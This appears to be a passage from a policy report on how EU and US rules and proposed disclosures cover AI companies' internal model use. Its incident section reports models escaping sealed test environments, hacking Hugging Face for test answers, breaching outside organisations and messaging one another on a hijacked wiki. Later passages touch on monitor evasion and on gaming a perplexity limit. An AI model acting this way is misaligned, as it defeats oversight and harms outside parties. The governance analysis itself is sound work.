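Even if the law covers internal use in principle, two exemptions might apply. One, Article 2(6), covers systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A company could try to claim this exemption for a model it never plans to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Kwon and Casper think this claim should fail because using AI to build the next commercial product is product development, and the exemption is meant for cases such as models that researchers build to study safety.

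Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. If giving a model to staff counts as putting it into service, the exemption ends on the day of internal deployment; otherwise, it could last for years. Its scope also depends on whether "research" means only research on the model or also research that the model does.

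Most leading companies show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories promise to assess risks over a model's whole life, including before release. They must give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed model report when they place the model on the market. Charnock and colleagues note that this report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. The AI Office would therefore learn about the internal use only at release.

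For a model used only inside a company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. But if an internal model counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, the company should arguably have to submit a model report as well.

### The agents that escaped

The first serious test of these rules came from accidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a security test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a stronger, unreleased model, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations.

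The AI Office gained its enforcement powers three days later. It can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order companies to reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask them to withdraw a model (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It prefers to begin with informal talks. The unit that enforces these rules had 36 people, according to The Next Web. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one, so the unit had about one person per company.

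*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the escapes, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and requested more. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

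By December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3 percent of annual worldwide sales, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic if its third-quarter sales rate held for a year.

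The companies' best defence is that the escapes happened during testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face breach mainly on an internal research model it had never released, while the reporting duties apply to models on the market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 2(8) also doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. But the companies had meant to test in sealed environments, so the Commission would have to argue that a test becomes a real-world test when the model escapes.

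*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones. The Commission's case is helped by the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't an internal-only model. The argument for a duty to report would have been weaker if the unreleased model had acted alone.

A ruling on the escapes might not settle whether the Act covers AI research automation. The exemption was written to protect testing a model before anyone relies on it. Staff who use a model every day to write training code are doing more than testing it, so the Commission could lose the case about the escapes and still have a good argument that the Act covers this internal use. The Commission is at least aware of the issue, since its scientific advisers held a special meeting on 9 October about loss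 of control and recursive self-improvement.

### Bills and voluntary tests in Washington

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers of advanced AI give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, and would ban them from deploying a model without complying. The bill defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access to the model. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could refuse to hand over anything about an internal model, and the ban would have no effect because the company wasn't going to release the model anyway. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

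Anthropic has been circulating a draft of its own, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would struggle to prove this about a model they had never been able to test. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. If the final version overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing their rules on internal use, it would remove the main American source of regular reports on internal models.

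Companies voluntarily let governments test some models before release. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI let the British and American governments' AI testing institutes try to defeat unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. Those tests mainly protect against misuse by customers, since staff often use versions with fewer safeguards. Government organisations also tested Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement, but Anthropic didn't need their approval to give it to its own staff. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to submit a model for testing, and a company that doesn't plan to release a model has little reason to volunteer it.

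### One model, thirteen weeks

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws. It is often unclear whether they cover internal use. Companies assess a model at fixed moments, although it keeps changing. Regulators don't know which internal models exist, so they can't ask about them.

Suppose a company's staff start using a new model on 4 January 2027. The company never releases the model but improves it every week, working at twice the old pace. By 5 April it has made 13 improvements, each equal to about two weeks of progress at the old pace, so the April version is about six months of such progress ahead of January's.

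| Law | What the company owes in January | What officials have by 5 April |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A review of its risk assessment, if the use is "extensive" | One confidential summary |
| RAISE Act | The same, and registration | The registration and one confidential summary |
| EU AI Act, if it covers internal use | An assessment, which it repeats after material changes | The general framework, and perhaps a model report |
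| EU AI Act, if it doesn't | Nothing | Nothing about this model |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, if it were law | Code, data and weights, if officials ask | Nothing, unless they knew to ask |

In California the company first decides whether it is using the model extensively. If it starts with one team in January and adds another every week, the law doesn't specify when the use becomes extensive. The company also writes its own criteria for when a change to a model requires new disclosures. Each week for 13 weeks, it could correctly decide that two weeks' worth of progress is too little to matter, and never reassess the half-year of progress these improvements add up to. The quarterly summary in March could then be based on the January assessment. Officials would have no test results to check it against, because both state laws require only summaries.

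New York would know from the company's registration that it develops frontier models, which would help the state work out whom to ask. The registration wouldn't reveal this particular model.

The EU's approach is better suited to a model that keeps changing, at least on paper. Under the Code of Practice, a company reassesses a model when it changes the computing used to train or run the model, or the tools the model can use. It must also update its model report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier case that the model is safe no longer holds. But the company again decides which changes are material, and it could treat all 13 weekly changes as immaterial.

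Officials rarely have another source of information. Customers complain about released models and outside researchers publish tests of them, but neither group can examine an internal model. The regulator may not even learn of an incident if the company misses it. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. The Next Web reports that outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI later sent the Commission an incident report. Outsiders could find the posts because they were on the public internet, but they would have had nothing to find if the agents had written them on a company's own servers.

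### Reporting every three months at a faster pace

The short deadlines in these laws, such as New York's 72 hours or the Code's five days for a cybersecurity breach, apply only after something goes wrong. A lab whose research speeds up smoothly has no incident to report, so outsiders depend on its regular reports, which are much slower.

At twice the old pace, a quarterly report covers what used to be six months of progress, and the yearly review of a company's framework covers what used to be two years. In the earlier example, a dangerous capability lies 24 months of progress at the old pace beyond its first sign. If the company assesses its models just before each quarterly report, officials hear of the sign within three months. If it assesses them at the start of the quarter and reports at the end, they hear three to six months after the sign appears. The table compares the resulting warning,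 in calendar months, with what outsiders get if they first learn of the sign when the company releases a model after four months.

| Speed-up factor | Quarterly report, fresh assessment | Quarterly report, three-month-old assessment | Release after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 to 12 | 6 to 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 to 6 | 0 to 3 | 2 |
| 10 | −0.6 to 2.4 | −3.6 to −0.6 | −1.6 |

A report with a fresh assessment gives officials one to four months more warning than the release would. At a factor of 4 that is a large improvement, because it can extend two months of warning to as many as six. A report with the older assessment could arrive up to two months after the public had seen the sign.

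The calculation also assumes that the company noticed the sign and put it in the summary, and that somebody at the Office of Emergency Services understood what it meant.

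## What disclosures would narrow the gap, and what would they cost?

Companies could tell outsiders far more than the law requires. Proposals for further disclosure would change when companies share information, what they share, or who receives it.

In the toy calculation, warning time is *D*/*v* − *L*, so each month that a company cuts from its disclosure lag adds a month of warning at any speed. The table again puts the dangerous capability 24 months of progress at the old pace beyond its first sign, and gives the warning in calendar months. The public heard about Claude Mythos Preview after a lag of six weeks.

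| Speed-up factor | Lag of four months | Lag of six weeks | No lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 | −1.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The last column shows the most that disclosure alone can achieve. If a lab working at ten times the old pace published everything on the day it happened, outsiders would still have only about ten weeks.

### Getting the news out earlier

A company could describe its internal models in the system card of each released model or in a separate regular report. Charnock and colleagues point out that the system card is less work but appears only with a release. Disclosure would then still wait for a release, and research uses unconnected to a released model may never be disclosed. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report, due every 90 days or whenever the company's internal use changes significantly, whichever comes sooner.

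The difficulty is deciding what counts as significant. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would have a company update its report whenever something invalidates its published safety case, the documented argument that its use of a model is safe. The depth of each report would depend on how much capability or risk had grown since the last one. Measuring from the last report could close the loophole in the state laws that would let a company dismiss each of 13 weekly improvements as insignificant.

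The company would still have to notice the change itself, and Charnock and colleagues worry that frequent triggers would tempt companies to rush. Faster progress would make this worse. If a company owed a report for every three months of progress at the old pace, it would owe one every six weeks at *v* = 2 and every nine days at *v* = 10.

METR already does something similar from outside the labs. It designed its Frontier Risk Report to assess whole companies instead of single models, and to do so periodically, without waiting for model releases. The first report covered 16 February to 16 March and came out on 19 May. METR has also proposed a way to better inform the public about loss-of-control risks.

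Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before deploying a model internally and give it to staff with clearance and the relevant government agencies. Officials would then learn about a model before most of the staff could use it, so their disclosure lag would be zero or negative. The public's lag would not change. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer access to energy and help with security in return.

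In an essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo proposes that once a company's models reach an agreed score on certain benchmarks, the company should publish its best internal results on every important capability measure. It should also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it is still using internally. Publishing the scores would shorten the disclosure lag, and opening the models would shorten the release lag, at least for researchers. Kokotajlo thinks the access would multiply the brainpower spent checking the models for hidden problems by 10 to 1,000. He would also have the company publish a safety case for public comment and let its employees criticise it online without asking permission.

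### Telling outsiders how fast the research is going

An official who learns early that a better model exists still doesn't know whether the speed-up factor is 2 or 4. Charnock and colleagues list facts that would help, in four groups:

- Capabilities: how internal models relate to released ones, how they score on tests of AI research skills, and where their abilities differ, for instance in hacking.
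- Usage: what the models do, whether they work for seconds or days without a person steering them, and what share of the changes to the training code a human expert reviews.
- Safety measures: how the company monitors the models, whether it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how the models score on tests for misalignment.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, roughly how many people have access, and how often it reviews its rules.

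The most useful disclosure for judging the pace of research is the share of the company's own AI use that goes to unreleased models, averaged over the month before publication. If that share rose from 20 to 60 percent in three months, outsiders could infer that staff had a model much more useful than the products on sale, even if the company never described it.

But the item as worded might not reveal this, because Charnock and colleagues also count released models that staff use for AI research. A company could report a very high share even if its staff used only models that customers already had, so it would have to report the figure for unreleased models separately.

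For companies unwilling to publish the whole list, they recommend four items: the worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, the difference in abilities between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of training-code changes that experts review. Only the second bears directly on the capability gap. They also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave it a lower priority. That may be right for judging safety, but it seems a mistake for judging the gap, because the date internal use began is the figure outsiders most often lack when they try to calculate a release lag. Publishing it would take a company almost no work, and it is hard to see how a rival could use it.

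Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements of how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. One is the capital share, the proportion of research spending that goes to things like computing instead of people. This share should rise if AI takes over researchers' work, but it also rises when chips get more expensive, so they recommend reading several measurements together. For example, rising use of AI for high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if the number of faults found in AI-written work were also rising.

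Chan and colleagues think outsiders could use public sources to estimate how many researchers a company has and how it divides its computing. They suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. An industry figure would protect each company's secrets but could badly mislead anyone estimating the warning time. If three labs have speed-up factors of 1.2, 1.2 and 3.6, the average is 2, which suggests eight months of warning at a four-month lag, but the fastest lab would leave less than three months. Governments would therefore need each company's figure, even if they published only the average.

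METR made a similar request in its March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, asking the US government to measure how much the leading developers had automated their research.

Disclosing these figures would let outsiders estimate the speed-up factor, and so forecast the next release more accurately. It would not shorten any lag or slow any lab, so the capability gap would be as large as before, but its effects would surprise outsiders less.

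### Outsiders with the access of staff

Until recently, outside testers often got only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to an employee's. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), AI company leaders committed to giving evaluators this access in September 2026, as the first step in a call to pace AI development.

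In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and a place to work. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought their terms fell well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

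The arrangement cuts the disclosure lag almost to zero for the evaluators, but everyone else must still wait until the evaluators publish. It therefore helps outsiders only to the extent that the evaluators are allowed to publish.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, the team will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. The team can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

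The right to explain removals is valuable, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. The rule on conversations could seriously limit evaluators if they ever study the pace of research at OpenAI, because OpenAI would have to confirm accounts from interviews before anyone could publish them. Much of what METR learned about why Anthropic had sped up came from interviews, and no database records which experiments a researcher would have skipped without AI.

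The pilots won't measure how much AI speeds up research. OpenAI says its first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo Research will look for signs that models undermine their makers, and METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. These are important questions, but outsiders could get reassuring answers to all of them without learning how fast research is moving.

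To narrow the gap, evaluators would need the right to publish an overall speed-up factor with its range, and the date each model became available to staff in general. They would also need to publish on fixed dates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent problems. That route matters when research is moving fast, because an evaluator who finds a dangerous capability the week after a quarterly report shouldn't have to wait 12 weeks to report it.

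A commenter under the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* proposed that whenever at least ten people at a lab can use a model, at least one person at the evaluator METR must be able to use it too. This rule would be much harder to evade than California's undefined term "extensively", and it would cover a model that a company gave to only one research team.

Evaluators must also be independent enough for people to believe them. Anthropic says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is doubtful that Goodfire's role at OpenAI meets that standard. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work.

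### What openness would cost

Published details could help competitors. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a company whose figures reveal a new pretraining run well before the model comes out. They would let the company inform auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay, and let it scale or round its computing figures. An overall speed-up factor is safer still, because a rival can't learn from it how to go faster.

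Opening internal models to 10,000 researchers is riskier, because a rival would need only one willing account holder to begin distilling a model that isn't for sale. The company could probably detect one person collecting answers in bulk, but it would have more trouble detecting fifty accounts that each collected a few.

Disclosure might also intensify a race between companies. Charnock and colleagues expect that if a company reveals it has moved a lot of computing to internal models, rivals may feel compelled to do the same. These researchers would keep the figure private in such cases. Kokotajlo, however, thinks rivals already race about as hard as they can.

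The toy calculation gives an idea of how wrong he would have to be for openness to backfire. Cutting the disclosure lag from four months to six weeks adds two and a half months of warning. At *v* = 2, the gain disappears if publishing makes the leading lab 26 percent faster. At *v* = 4, it would have to become 71 percent faster, because at that speed the lag takes up most of the time outsiders have. So the race objection is strongest when research is only modestly faster, which is where Anthropic seems to be in 2026. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a company that feels hurried would also test its models less.

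Disclosing some facts would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour, which a company can describe fairly safely, from the monitors that catch violations. A published description of a monitor could help a thief, or a misaligned model that read it, evade the monitor. Every outsider who receives information is also another target for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive.

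In January 2025, METR asked companies to protect whistleblowers better and to publish their rules for deciding when to build a larger model, when to disclose a dangerous capability and how to limit the risks of internal use. It didn't ask them to reveal everything about unreleased models. Publishing these rules reveals little sensitive information, but outsiders also learn little about the pace of progress from them unless somebody reports when a company has applied them.

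The work itself seems affordable. Charnock and colleagues haven't estimated the cost but expect most of it at the start, when a company must inventory its internal models. After that, the company can reuse test results and the quarterly summaries it already has to send to California. Hosting evaluators takes more effort. The commenter who proposed the ten-person rule had worked on an early collaboration between Anthropic and METR, and recalled that it was hard to keep a model running for outsiders while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems.

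Companies might respond to a duty to disclose by looking less hard for problems, since they can't report what they haven't found. Confidential reviews reduce that temptation, which is why Charnock and colleagues suggest them. A fixed list of required measurements would reduce it further. If every company had to report its speed-up factor each quarter, a company that hadn't measured it would have to say so.

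False alarm is the harm from disclosure most likely to affect the public. An official who reacts to the highest of METR's estimates for Anthropic may plan for far less warning time than there really is. Chan and colleagues warn that fast progress could push governments into overly broad or unenforceable restrictions. But vague news also causes alarm, as the cryptography announcements of December showed, and regular figures would be less frightening than a single one. If the estimates for three successive quarters are 1.9, 1.8 and 2.0, readers can see that nothing dramatic is happening, even if they don't know exactly what 1.9 means.

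### Different facts for different readers

Most of these costs depend on who gets the information. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a general public report along with detailed confidential ones for evaluators such as METR and for regulators. Their suggestions come out roughly like this:

| Information | Public | Evaluators or regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Relation of internal models to released ones | After a short delay | At once |
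| Computing used by internal models | Rounded or scaled figures | Actual figures |
| What the models do | Broad kinds of task | Exact uses and degree of autonomy |
| Safeguards | A general or redacted account | Detailed documents |
| Share of training-code changes that experts review | Possibly nothing | The figure |

For now, they let the companies decide which column each item goes in. This is a weakness, because the companies have an interest in moving items to the right.

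Confidential reports can also mislead without anyone noticing. Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders may be unable to check a report, but think companies have little reason to lie in a written record that could be used against them later. Anthropic's private and public statements in August described the same speed-up very differently, which suggests that selective emphasis is a likelier problem than lying. The best protection against selective emphasis is to have evaluators who see both versions.

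The overall speed-up factor should be disclosed publicly, not only to regulators. Regulators can act on a confidential figure only within their existing powers, and legislators who haven't seen it have no reason to expand those powers. Researchers, companies and voters also form expectations about AI, and a figure that only regulators know won't make the next release less surprising to them.

### Limiting the pace

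When AI research moves very fast, even full disclosure gives outsiders little warning, so some people want to limit the pace itself. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

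As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, an idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word (in practice, every correct piece of a word) a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would presumably bar a lab from going below a set score without further safeguards.

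Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a lab that had reached the limit could continue with reinforcement learning. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing down this kind of training for safety reasons after the incidents of summer 2026.

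Companies usually want to look good on benchmarks, but under a limit a company would want to look slightly worse than it is. It could game the test by training a model to predict the test text badly without making the model any worse at research.

One advantage of perplexity here is that a lab can measure it without releasing the model, as soon as pretraining ends and before staff have a useful model to work with. Limits on what labs may build could therefore apply to unreleased models, while limits on what they may sell would be counterproductive.

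Suppose a lab works at *v* = 4, with a four-month lag, and reaches a limit after the first sign of a dangerous capability appears. If it has to stop improving its models for six months while it demonstrates its safeguards, outsiders' warning rises from two months to eight, compared with six under instant disclosure. But if the limit applies only to releases, staff keep improving the model internally, the lag becomes ten months, and the gap on release day grows from 16 old months to 40. Outsiders would then see the first sign four months after the lab had the dangerous capability.

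Unlike disclosure, limits also delay useful models along with dangerous ones and allow labs that don't sign to overtake those that do. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies stood to gain from shaping the controls they were calling for. One possibility is a measure that favors them, since a lab that is especially good at reinforcement learning would lose least from a limit on text prediction.

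Somebody would also have to check that labs keep to a limit, so the two approaches depend on each other. Unless evaluators had access to it, a lab could hide a model that broke the limit as easily as any other internal model. Cotra's objection that nobody has settled methods for measuring risk matters less here, because perplexity is much simpler to measure. Evaluators could probably verify that a lab was under the limit long before they could tell whether the limit was set at the right level.

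The two labs' published scores are useful even without an agreement. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's release of data on its models' perplexity over time an excellent sign. If companies added unreleased models to such data, with the dates when staff got access to them, outsiders could follow at least one part of progress as it happened.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, goes furthest in combining openness with limits. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes its central idea as a deal between the United States and China under which anyone could see almost everything that any AI researcher can see, and run almost any experiment that a researcher can run. The parties would then discuss research they disliked and might agree to ban it. The deal would cut the disclosure lag to nearly zero and let governments lower the speed-up factor directly. The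 transparency would also reveal every company's methods to its rivals, which would be reckless unless an agreement kept them all from using those methods to race.
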